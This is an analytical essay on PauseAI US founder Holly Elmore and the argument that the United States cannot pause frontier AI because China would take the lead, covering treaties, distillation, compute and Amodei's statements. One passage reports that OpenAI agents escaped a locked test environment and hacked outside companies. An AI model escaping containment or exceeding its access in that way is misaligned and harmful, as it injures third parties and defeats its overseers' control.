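# Holly Elmore on the US–China race argument against pausing AI

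## Who is Holly Elmore, and what is the race argument against a pause?

Holly Elmore is the founder and executive director of PauseAI US, an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. She worries that companies will go on to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, before anyone knows how to control it. The objection she meets most often is the race argument, that the United States must not pause because China would then take the lead. Members of the US government and heads of technology companies also use this argument, often against measures much milder than a pause.

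### From biology to PauseAI US

Before working on AI, Elmore earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard, then researched wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a think tank. In a project proposal on the funding site Manifund, she described her thesis as a "minimal dissertation", which she wrote because she was no longer sure she wanted an academic career. In an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said she had known the arguments about dangerous AI for about ten years but had not worked on them herself. She knew them through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

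The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the matter urgent for her. In a WXXI public radio interview, *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (31 March 2026), she recalled her surprise that a computer could now talk naturally, and at how OpenAI had got there. By her account, OpenAI had gone from GPT-2 to GPT-3 by adding compute (the hardware and processing used to train and run a model) to a method it already had. If that was enough, capabilities would keep rising quickly, and might rise faster still once AI helped to build AI.

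A March 2023 open letter moved Elmore to act. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Polls that followed showed wide public support for regulating AI. Elmore told The Inside View that people in AI safety had long assumed the public would not understand the issue and politicians would think anyone who raised it was crazy. The polls persuaded her that this was no longer true and that a public campaign was the obvious next step. Fewer people agreed than she had expected, so she began one herself. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, she said she had seen an approach nobody was trying.

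Elmore's first protest brought 25 people to Meta's building in San Francisco to object to the company's open release of its language models. Her second was one of seven around the world aimed at the British government's AI safety summit. In March 2026 she told WXXI that PauseAI US had 35 local groups and had just held what she described as the largest AI safety protest in American history. She also said in that interview that she has never done technical AI work. Some of her replies on China depend on how Chinese companies train their models, and those claims need evidence from other sources. She does have first-hand knowledge of the people involved, since she knew many of Anthropic's employees before the company existed.

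PauseAI US summarizes its demand as "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." Its main aim is the treaty, but it also asks for federal and state safeguards on frontier development. Much of its daily work is getting volunteers to meet and call their representatives. While the RAISE Act, a New York bill on frontier AI, awaited the governor's signature, the group asked its New York members to call her office and urge her to sign.

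As its name suggests, PauseAI US was for some time roughly a branch of a larger body. PauseAI consists of an international entity, PauseAI Global, and national organisations that are legally separate and set their own national strategies. PauseAI has included PauseAI US in its network and listed Elmore among the heads of its national chapters, but the international body has since withdrawn its endorsement. In its statement *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, which drew a long argument on the forum LessWrong, it gave one of its principles on people who build AI as "We do not attack their character". Elmore does judge such people publicly, and on WXXI she refused to praise even well-meaning staff who join AI companies to make them safer. The two organisations disagree about how to treat opponents, though both still want an international pause. PauseAI Global's official positions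 therefore can't be assumed to be Elmore's.

### What Elmore means by a pause

PauseAI Global and Elmore also describe the pause slightly differently. PauseAI Global wants to halt the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards are in place, and says it is not asking for a permanent stop to development. Elmore's definition, from early 2024, does not include that assurance. She described a pause as indefinite and global, and applied it to AI more advanced than what already existed, meaning training runs that take significantly more resources. People could keep using existing models.

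The pause would end when further development was safe. Elmore told WXXI that she wants a scientific consensus that the next step is safe, along with democratic agreement to whatever risk remains. She cited the physics laboratory CERN as a model. It took seriously a fear that one of its experiments might create a black hole and, as she remembers it, got the estimated probability down to about 10⁻²⁶. She would like that level of certainty for AI, though it is far from clear that anyone could reach it. She said in 2024 that if fifty years of pause brought no progress on safety, it would be clearer that the world should simply stop. When the blogger Scott Alexander sorted participants in a debate about pausing AI into camps, she told him to put her under "stop", although she prefers the word "pause".

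Elmore is mainly concerned about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a powerful AI system. Some who share that fear favour what Alexander called a surgical pause, which means letting development continue while there is still something useful to learn from it, then halting it shortly before it becomes dangerous. Elmore thinks this makes no sense as policy. She told The Inside View that nobody knows when that point will come, and that anyone who did would already have solved much of the problem. Governments are also slow, so a campaign has to ask for a pause well before it is needed.

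The race argument is stronger against a pause as Elmore defines it, an indefinite halt, than against a surgical pause. A country with a lead of some months can halt for some months and still be ahead, but no lead is long enough to cover an indefinite halt. If the United States stopped alone on Elmore's terms, it would sooner or later fall behind any rival that kept going. Much of the argument's force against her position therefore depends on whether she wants the United States to stop first, without China.

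### The race argument, step by step

People who use the race argument seldom spell it out. In full it has four premises:

1. The most advanced AI gives decisive power to the country that has it.
2. China would continue if the United States stopped.
3. Chinese leadership in AI would be worse than the risks of continued American development.
4. No enforceable agreement between the two countries can be reached in time.

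Therefore the United States must not pause.

The race argument depends on the claim that advanced AI will give decisive power, such as a military or economic advantage that the other side could not undo. If AI were merely a valuable industry, falling behind would cost money, and governments accept that kind of cost for the sake of safety in medicines and aviation. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" (2024) is the best-known attempt to show that AI will give a decisive advantage.

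The comparison between a Chinese lead and the risks of American development is where most of the difficulty lies, and it helps to write it down. Suppose that an American pause would raise the probability of Chinese leadership by *q* and lower the probability of loss of control by *r*. Let *C* be the harm from Chinese leadership and *L* the harm from loss of control. If we ignore the other costs and benefits of a pause, the race argument works only if

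*q* × *C* > *r* × *L*.

As an invented example, suppose that loss of control would be ten times as bad as Chinese leadership, and that a pause would make Chinese leadership 50 percentage points more likely. The argument then fails if the pause cuts the risk of losing control by more than 5 percentage points. Someone who thinks loss of control means human extinction will put *L* much higher, so even a very small *r* may be enough to defeat the argument for them.

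The race argument also depends heavily on the claim about China's conduct. If China would carry on regardless of an American pause, *q* is large. But the pause would then only delay the danger, because a Chinese laboratory could lose control of a superintelligence just as an American one could, so *r* is small. Evidence that China could not carry on at the same pace would therefore weaken the argument on both sides of the inequality, by lowering *q* and raising *r*.

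Without the claim about agreements, the other premises count only against a unilateral pause, in which the United States halts with no matching commitment from China. They don't count against a treaty under which both countries stop and each can check on the other. Anyone who uses the race argument against Elmore's actual proposal has to explain why such a treaty is out of reach, and this is the premise that people making the argument most often leave out.

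### The argument in use

Alex Karp's version of the race argument concedes an unusual amount. Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the American military and intelligence services. On 31 March 2026 Evan Dawson, the host of the WXXI programme, read Elmore a statement in which Karp called those who want a pause Luddites "not living in reality" and said they were in effect proposing to let America's enemies win. Without adversaries, he added, "I'd be very much in favor of pausing A.I. completely." His case against a pause therefore rests entirely on what other countries would do, and on the unstated assumption that nobody can get them to stop as well. Elmore answered by describing a treaty. She said it would not be global unless China agreed, and that it would include means of verification, so that neither side had to take the other at its word.

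By September 2026 the argument had moved to the centre of American politics. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk had backed the idea. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed any government role in it. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper’s AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Johnson said on CNN on 13 September that China "will overlap" the United States if the government begins to regulate AI development. Two days later, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he told reporters that there could be no moratorium, "Because then we will lose our edge to China", which he said would have serious consequences for national security.

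Two things in the Reuters report are hard to reconcile with this. Johnson said that companies that want to slow down should do so, but if slower development gives China the edge, it presumably does so whether Congress or the companies choose it. Johnson also rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, but expected President Trump and President Xi to "make commitments to one another" on AI when they met later that month, which suggests he thought the two countries could agree on something.

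Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has supplied the parts of the argument that Johnson left out. In June 2026, he ranked the dangers and put a Chinese lead first (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September he went further, saying there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that nothing else would matter if it pulled away (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). This is about as strong as the claim of decisive power can get. Bessent gave no estimate of the risks of racing.

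On 15 September, the day of Johnson's remarks to reporters, Bessent testified to the House Financial Services Committee. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report in which Bessent said that AI laboratories should answer for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Bracken (2026), in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, reports that he also urged Congress not to exempt the companies from liability and called for more American open-source models to "push back against China". So Bessent wanted the US to keep its lead but would still accept some burdens on the companies.

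It is harder to tell how far the two governments could agree. The experts Qi interviewed saw American talk of slowing down as a way to hold China back, and one of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really do it. Such suspicion makes a treaty less likely. But the interviews are weak evidence, because the experts were responding to a plan from an American company head who also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, and nobody had offered them a halt that bound both countries equally. Then in November Bessent announced that the two governments had set up a dialogue on "super intelligence". According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), the dialogue covers the testing of advanced models and communication about serious incidents, and it contains no commitment to slow development. The two governments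 can evidently talk about the danger, but an enforceable pause would require much more of them.

### Where Elmore's replies strike

Elmore answers the race argument in several ways. She proposes a verified treaty that includes China, rejecting the premise that no enforceable agreement can be reached in time. She says that Chinese companies keep up through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, and so denies that China would continue at anything like its present pace if the United States stopped. She warns that there may be no way to be sure of controlling a superintelligence. This counters the premise that Chinese leadership would be worse than the risks of continued American development, and it casts doubt on whether the country that built the system would hold the decisive power. She also calls the race an excuse for the companies, which contradicts none of the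 four premises but questions the credibility of the executives who assert that China would carry on.

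## Why does Elmore say the race story serves the AI companies?

On WXXI on 31 March 2026, Elmore made her fullest case that the race is an excuse. Dawson had played her a clip of Anthropic's Dario Amodei telling Fox News why nobody could stop AI development. She responded with two independent claims. The first was about motive, that this story relieves the people building AI of blame. The second was factual, that the story gets the competition with China wrong.

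### The bus that nobody can stop

In the clip, Amodei compared AI to a bus that people cannot stop but may be able to steer. His company, Anthropic, is one of six or seven American companies doing this work, and he said the others would continue if it stopped. If they all stopped, he said, "then China would beat us".

Elmore called the race story "the most exculpating narrative". Someone who accepts it can believe that they have no real choice, because somebody will build superintelligence anyway, and that the incentives are to blame. She thinks the story has most of its effect inside the companies. Anthropic hired people who were afraid of superintelligence, and she said that to keep them, Amodei needs them to believe that very particular circumstances make it acceptable to build the dangerous thing themselves.

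By 2023, according to Elmore, nearly everyone she knew who had joined an AI company to make it safer had found a reason to stay. One was that OpenAI had to keep its lead so that the race would not speed up. Another was that they would be "in the room" when somebody made the decisive choice, and could say no. Elmore doubts they would, because people who don't object early on are unlikely to do so at the pivotal moment, and in the meantime money, interesting work and insider status give them reasons to keep quiet.

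Elmore's testimony is about her own acquaintances, whose choices she already disapproved of, and there is some evidence against it. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, reports that Anthropic employees warned publicly in September 2026 that AI's present course could lead to human extinction, so at least some of the staff had not been talked out of their fears.

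Even if Elmore is right about all of them, it is still an open question whether China would carry on if America stopped. A drug company profits from claiming that its drug works, but the claim can still be true. A speaker's motive is a reason to give their word less weight and look for other evidence.

Commercial motive is also a poor guide to which statements are false, because it can explain opposite positions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in front may gain from a rule that slows everyone, but it may also gain from the claim that nobody can slow down.

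Elmore has a stronger case on the logic of the bus argument. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. The usual way out is an enforceable agreement. So even if the bus argument is entirely true, it supports a treaty at least as well as it supports building. Elmore said that Amodei "knows very well that there are other options like governance". She added that Anthropic's lobbyists work against state regulation while Amodei asks for regulation in public, but she named no bill. Amodei maintains that the company has long argued for well-considered rules.

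There is a further gap. "Someone else would do it" excuses very little if the someone else can only do it by copying you.

### The boat and the water-skier

Elmore told WXXI that only about five companies, all American, do very large training runs on their own. She said Chinese companies keep up through distillation, leaks and corporate espionage. She compared them to a water-skier, who stays just behind the boat and can never pass it because the boat is pulling. She accused Amodei of lying by talking as though an Anthropic shutdown would not affect anyone else's progress.

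In rough terms, distillation means training one model, the student, to answer as a stronger model, the teacher, does. A company sends the teacher a very large number of questions, keeps the answers, and trains its own model on them. If *x* is a question and *y* is the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's parameters *θ* to raise log *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *x*), the log-probability that the student would give that answer. This saves the company much of the cost of producing good examples. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that spares Chinese labs from investing in their own data pipelines. Anthropic complains that these labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers.

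For distillation to work, the student has to be a capable model already, which takes chips, engineers and a great deal of text. Anthropic notes that distilling effectively also needs a minimum amount of compute. The student can't learn from the teacher's answers how to do what the teacher can't, so a lab that only copied would stay behind the lab it copied. But it can also do its own research, for example by letting its model practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

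Anthropic says Chinese labs are close behind American ones because of talent, evasion of American export controls and distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. It says that OpenAI and Google have condemned distillation too. All three companies sell the models being copied, and Anthropic wants Congress to act against distillation, so they have reason to exaggerate how much Chinese labs depend on it. But if Chinese labs do depend on American models, it is harder to argue that they would easily overtake American labs once those models stopped improving.

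*America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, pointed out this tension and asked whether the United States could slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. It tentatively answered yes, but acknowledged that its evidence was mostly "a few interesting tweets". It also noted that Chinese labs invented several techniques that American labs now use. The essay proposed measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones, which would settle much of this argument.

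The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by a group that forecasts AI development, agrees with Elmore that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. That weakens the race argument on both sides of its comparison of harms.

### How big the lead is, and where it comes from

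Chinese labs also depend on American chips, and this dependence may matter more. Anthropic cites government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips that US law bars from sale to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. China's own production is small by comparison. According to one analysis in the paper, Huawei's output, measured in total processing power, will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Halting American training runs would not by itself reduce that access.

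Estimates of America's lead vary with what people measure. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put America's total compute at ten times China's in 2025 and estimated that this gave it a lead of one to two years. Anthropic, comparing the models themselves, estimates a lead of "at least several months". Both estimates could be right, since part of the difference may come from what Chinese labs gain through distillation and theft.

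The lead also depends heavily on American trade policy. Astral Codex Ten reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. The direct chip sales then under discussion would reduce the overall advantage to about 2 times. The post argues that the safety rules then under debate would have little effect by comparison, adding perhaps 1–2% to the cost of training. That estimate does not cover a pause, which would cost far more.

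Elmore's comparison supports the claim that China would slow down, but it does not show that China could never overtake the United States. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the American lead is eight months and three quarters of Chinese progress comes from American models. If the United States halted alone, Chinese labs could keep distilling existing American models, which Elmore's pause would leave in use, and might draw level after about eight months. They would then have only their own research to rely on, and would advance at a quarter of their old speed. Even so, two years later they would be ahead by as much progress as they used to make in six months.

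The Chinese labs would stay behind for good only if they contributed nothing of their own, and even Anthropic, which has every reason to play down their contribution, calls their talent world-class. Given time, they could also make up the shortage of chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, China itself expects to take ten years to catch up in chip production. That is a long time in AI, but Elmore's pause has no fixed end. Her point about dependence is strong for a halt of a year or two, but if the United States alone halted indefinitely, that dependence would only delay China.

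Her example of a single company is weaker still. If only Anthropic closed, DeepSeek could distil the models of the other American companies.

American companies could also make their models harder to copy while continuing to train new ones. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so a company could restrict that access and guard its secrets better. Anthropic recommends roughly this, along with tighter chip controls. A company that kept its best models to itself would lose some sales, and spies might still get in. But someone could accept everything Elmore says about copying and still conclude that the United States should protect its models rather than pause.

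### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people working at companies that build frontier AI published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that there were more than 1,200 signatories by the next day.

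A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios reports that Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. So at least one company was able to stop training, if only briefly.

The letter did not ask for a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, admired how it separated preparing to intervene from intervening now, and "pacing" from older words such as "pause" and "shutdown". That presumably helped attract signatures. It also meant that people could sign the letter and keep working on the next model.

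Elmore discussed the letter with the journalist Robert Wright on 30 July, in *The intensifying slow-AI-down vibe* (2026). They talked about whether it had asked for too little, whether AI builders are "just following orders", and why so many people who are hawkish about AI safety are also hawkish about China. The letter is mixed when judged by what she had said in March. Over a thousand insiders said publicly that the world might need to slow down, which is more than she had expected, but they asked the government to prepare and did not threaten to leave.

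The hawks' position can be explained without bad faith. Astral Codex Ten argues that people who take superintelligence seriously are naturally reluctant to let dictators have it. The more powerful you expect AI to be, the more you will fear both losing control of it and the Chinese Communist Party controlling it. That would produce the combination Elmore and Wright were discussing, whether or not Anthropic pays the person. Still, someone with both fears can always let the fear of the Party override the fear of losing control, which is also convenient at an AI company.

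### Amodei's change of position

Puel reports that in January 2026 Amodei considered it fundamentally impossible to slow or stop AI, because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed. By September he had called for companies to improve their models more slowly, citing the OpenAI incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make AI safer. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

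The plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this part at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) recounts Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over China. If they slowed down more than that, Chinese projects could pull ahead and would then be able to dominate democracies militarily, even if those projects kept control of their AI. Bauschard replies that Amodei never shows how a lead in models turns into military domination, which is a fair complaint about the passage.

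On this view, holding China back is part of the safety plan, because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes the essay asking Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Amodei also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. The position is coherent, but it makes agreement harder. Beijing was hostile to the essay, and *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

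On 6 December 2026 Amodei went further. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that he would support a pause, but only a verifiable global freeze that includes China. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he rated the chance of China joining as "very low" but said "we should try". He thought it more realistic that democracies would constrain China with export and security measures, while China limited its own development because AI threatens the Party. The week before, Anthropic had announced that it would wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors.

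Elmore's March charge no longer fits. Amodei no longer describes AI as something that happens to the companies, and the pause he says he would accept resembles the treaty she wants. His change of mind also suggests that AI development was never as unstoppable as he had claimed. They still disagree about what Anthropic should do while there is no treaty. Elmore thinks it should close, while Amodei thinks it should keep building, more slowly. In his September essay, he promises that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

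China is therefore still the reason for not stopping, and he gives up little by offering to pause on a condition he expects to fail. The offer may still be sincere, since someone who honestly believed that a Chinese lead would be a disaster would say the same. A better test of sincerity is how much money and political effort Anthropic puts into getting the agreement, compared with what it puts into the chip controls.

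## Does Elmore want the United States to pause alone or only together with China?

Elmore campaigns for a treaty that includes China, but she thinks the United States should pause even if China refuses.

### Her answers since 2024

In early 2024, a listener asked Elmore on The Inside View whether an American pause made sense if China did not pause too. She answered that "we should pause either way". She granted that a unilateral pause would not be a total solution, because others might still be building. But she found it strange that people would agree a pause was needed and then object that China might not join. To her, that meant choosing to "die earlier by not pausing ourselves". She also thought the United States, as the leader, would have to go first to give other countries confidence. She claimed no expertise on China ("I'm no diplomat").

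In the published transcript, that answer begins with Elmore saying she is "not a huge fan of worldwide treaty". This contradicts the rest of the interview, in which she asks for a global pause modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The phrase is more likely a transcription error than a rejection of treaties, because the transcript is rough. Where she asks for the global pause, for example, it has "mediated retreating", presumably for "mediated by treaty".

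She gave the same answer in *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, a podcast interview that the Future of Life Institute published on 29 February 2024. She said that if your neighbour is working on a bomb that could blow up, it makes no sense to start one that could blow up in your own face. She added that if America paused and China destroyed the world a year later, nobody would think China had won, because "we lived another year". The host objected that an American superintelligence might prevent a Chinese one, and that someone might trust American values and companies more. Elmore did not compare the two countries. She said that justifications like this one had led to the present situation, and that America "should be willing to pause first".

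Going first could mean that the United States stops regardless of what China does, stops for a while in the hope that China follows, or only offers to stop if China does. Elmore moved between these positions on The Inside View, and also said that an American offer to pause would help a lot if China was just trying to keep up. The race argument is a serious objection to an indefinite halt that China ignores, but it is no objection at all to an offer to stop if China does.

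Her clearest statement came in the discussion of Nate Sharpe's May 2025 forum post, *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* She wrote that she thought of PauseAI's pause as international. Another participant then quoted a line from PauseAI's website: "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now." Elmore replied that everyone has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever others do. Speaking for herself and not for PauseAI US, she added that unilateral pauses would make the world safer than no pause, because other countries would no longer have American frontier research to imitate. She later made the same point with the water-skier analogy.

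The quoted line comes from a proposal by the international body, PauseAI (2024). PauseAI adds in the proposal that nobody can expect a country to give up its competitive advantage for long if others do not pause too. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI describes its demand as primarily an international pause, under a treaty that China would have to sign.

By March 2026 Elmore was prioritising the treaty, which she told WXXI would not be global without China. Yet in the same interview she supported a proposal by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction in the United States alone, calling it "a good stopgap measure". That month Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* complained that opponents of a pause keep attacking a unilateral version that almost nobody supports, and challenged them to name someone who does. Elmore only partly fits that description, because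 she would prefer a unilateral pause to none but does not campaign for one.

### Is racing only a way to die sooner?

If superintelligence is certain to kill everyone no matter who builds it, Elmore is plainly right, because stopping gains some time and loses nothing. The race argument holds only if there is a reasonable chance that people would survive somebody building it.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on that chance. Score a good outcome as 1, Chinese dominance as 0.3, catastrophe as 0 and a treaty as 0.9. Suppose that if both countries race, the United States wins 80% of the time, and that if it pauses and no treaty follows, China wins. Let *d* be the probability of catastrophe, the same whoever builds the system, and *t* the probability that pausing first produces a treaty. Then

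value of racing = (1 − *d*) × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.86 × (1 − *d*)

value of pausing first = 0.9 × *t* + (1 − *t*) × 0.3 × (1 − *d*).

With a 90% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.86 × 0.1 = 0.086, and a pause that brings no treaty is worth 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If *t* is the chance that the pause brings a treaty, pausing first is better when 0.9*t* + 0.03(1 − *t*) > 0.086. This simplifies to 0.87*t* > 0.056, so the chance of a treaty only has to be above about 6%.

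If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, racing is worth 0.688 and a pause without a treaty is worth 0.24. For pausing to be worth more than racing, 0.66*t* must be more than 0.448, so *t*, the chance of a treaty, must be above about 68%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Value of racing | Value of pausing if no treaty follows | Chance of a treaty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.086 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.15 | 37% |
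| 20% | 0.688 | 0.24 | 68% |

Two people could therefore agree on everything about China and still disagree about whether the United States should pause first, because one of them is more worried about losing control of AI.

These calculations leave out the extra year of life Elmore mentions. In the 90% case, a pause that fails to bring a treaty scores only 0.056 lower than racing, so anyone who values the added time at more than that should pause even with no hope of a treaty. The delay might also make AI safer. If it gave researchers time to cut the risk in China from 90% to 71%, a unilateral pause would score slightly higher than racing even without a treaty. In the 20% case, no reduction in risk would be enough, because Chinese dominance scores at most 0.3 and racing scores 0.688.

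The sums also leave out the chance that the United States gets a treaty while it keeps building, so they understate the value of carrying on. Suppose that negotiating from the lead has a 20% chance of success. In the 90% case, carrying on is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.086, or about 0.249. To match that, pausing first would need a 25% chance of producing a treaty, five percentage points more than negotiating from the lead.

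### Would China follow?

A unilateral American pause might make an agreement less likely. China wants time to catch up, and the pause would provide it without China promising anything in return. The more the gap closed, the less reason China would have to sign. States normally disarm as part of a treaty, not before it. A nuclear power can scrap some warheads as a gesture and still deter an attack, but a country that stops training frontier models altogether gives up far more. If no agreement followed, the two countries would also be closer together as they approached superintelligence, and neither would have months to spare for safety work.

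One reply is that a halt is reversible. The United States would keep its chips and models, and the threat to start again would give China a reason to negotiate. This argument is stronger for a halt of a few months with a fixed end date than for Elmore's indefinite pause, partly for reasons she has given herself. When a Future of Life Institute interviewer worried that chips and better algorithms would build up during a pause and cause a burst of progress afterwards, she answered that engineers would take other jobs and perhaps not come back, that AI companies might lose funding, and that manufacturers would make fewer chips. These changes would make an American threat to restart less believable each year.

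The other reply is that leverage is not enough, because China also has to believe that the United States would keep an agreement. A first step that required a sacrifice would be evidence of that, but the United States could provide some evidence while giving up less. Astral Codex Ten quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at that spring's pause protests, who wants company leaders, and then the American and Chinese governments, to agree to a conditional pause in which nobody has to stop until the others do. This is close to the offer Elmore described in 2024, and it seems the better way to go first unless one already thinks the risk of catastrophe is very high.

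It is harder to judge whether China would respond. In 2024 Elmore suggested that it might want advanced AI less than Americans assume. She said that the Communist Party already had trouble keeping chatbots from criticising it, and that the government could decide centrally to stop. She had also heard from China experts that the country takes a longer view of history. She presented much of this as speculation. Her suggestion that China isn't very interested is less plausible now that its companies follow the American ones so closely. Her point about control is more convincing, because a party that worries about controlling chatbots would have good reason to worry about controlling a superintelligence.

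According to PauseAI, China was the only country to raise the possibility of a pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI safety. Elmore noted that others suspected China of wanting a pause because it was behind.

The signals from 2026 are mixed. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Again, the objection is to a plan that would keep China behind, not to a halt that would bind both countries equally.

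In March, Astral Codex Ten wrote that Xi had expressed some concern about the risks of AI and about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). The post called this "nothing super-strong", though more than the American government had done. Such concern falls well short of a willingness to stop developing AI.

Before talks between the two governments in September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, saw signs that progress was possible, though it didn't expect the talks to produce a treaty. The dialogue that Bessent announced in November is much less than a treaty.

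### What the treaty would contain

Elmore's design for a treaty relies on controlling hardware. She told WXXI that frontier training needs enormous numbers of chips, that their supply chain is fragile, and that at almost every step only one company can do the work. By her account, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes 90% of the chips. Parties to a treaty could limit production, track existing chips, and find the big data centres, which are visible from space. She described a picture of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in which a football field beside the buildings looks like a dot.

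Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. Elmore's pause would let people keep using existing models, so many data centres would keep running. Inspectors would have to get inside, or get reliable records from the chips, to tell whether a company was answering customers' questions or training a new model.

She suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, for this work. Another possibility is a central research institution like CERN. Every country could check what it does, and it might one day continue the research if that could be done safely. She was less sure about this idea in 2024, when she told the Future of Life Institute that a single organisation would still have plenty of incentive to rush and that she was wary of copying the Manhattan Project.

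Elmore leaves the details to the negotiators, but PauseAI's proposal is more specific. Any general model would need its agency's approval if it had more than 10¹² parameters, used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, or was expected to be more capable than GPT-4. Companies built more capable models than GPT-4 long ago, so a treaty signed now would need new limits. The proposal's verification methods include chip tracking, energy monitoring, financial intelligence, rewards for whistleblowers, and inspections of data centres and chip factories.

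Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a full agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of training and bans some research. Verification is central because the parties do not trust each other. PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign its treaty, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* describes a bilateral agreement that other countries join later. Starting with the United States and China seems more practical, since they are well ahead of the rest.

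The July 2026 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* judges that its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but says that the political will is missing and that advances in AI could make the plan less effective. PauseAI also expects technical progress to be a problem. As algorithms and chips improve, training a dangerous model will take less hardware, until perhaps someone can do it for a few thousand dollars. Counting chips would then achieve very little, so both proposals would also restrict some research or its publication.

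On WXXI, Elmore named two precedents, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the moratorium on human cloning. Cloning shows that people can decline to use a technology they have. But the United Nations declaration against it is not binding, and no country thought that giving up cloning would make it lose a war. Nuclear weapons are a closer match in military importance and in the need for inspections. However, the non-proliferation treaty let five countries keep their weapons, whereas a pause treaty would require the leaders in AI to stop. Elmore conceded in 2024 that the nuclear model might have too little enforcement for AI, because it is harder to know who is developing it.

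### Would China cheat?

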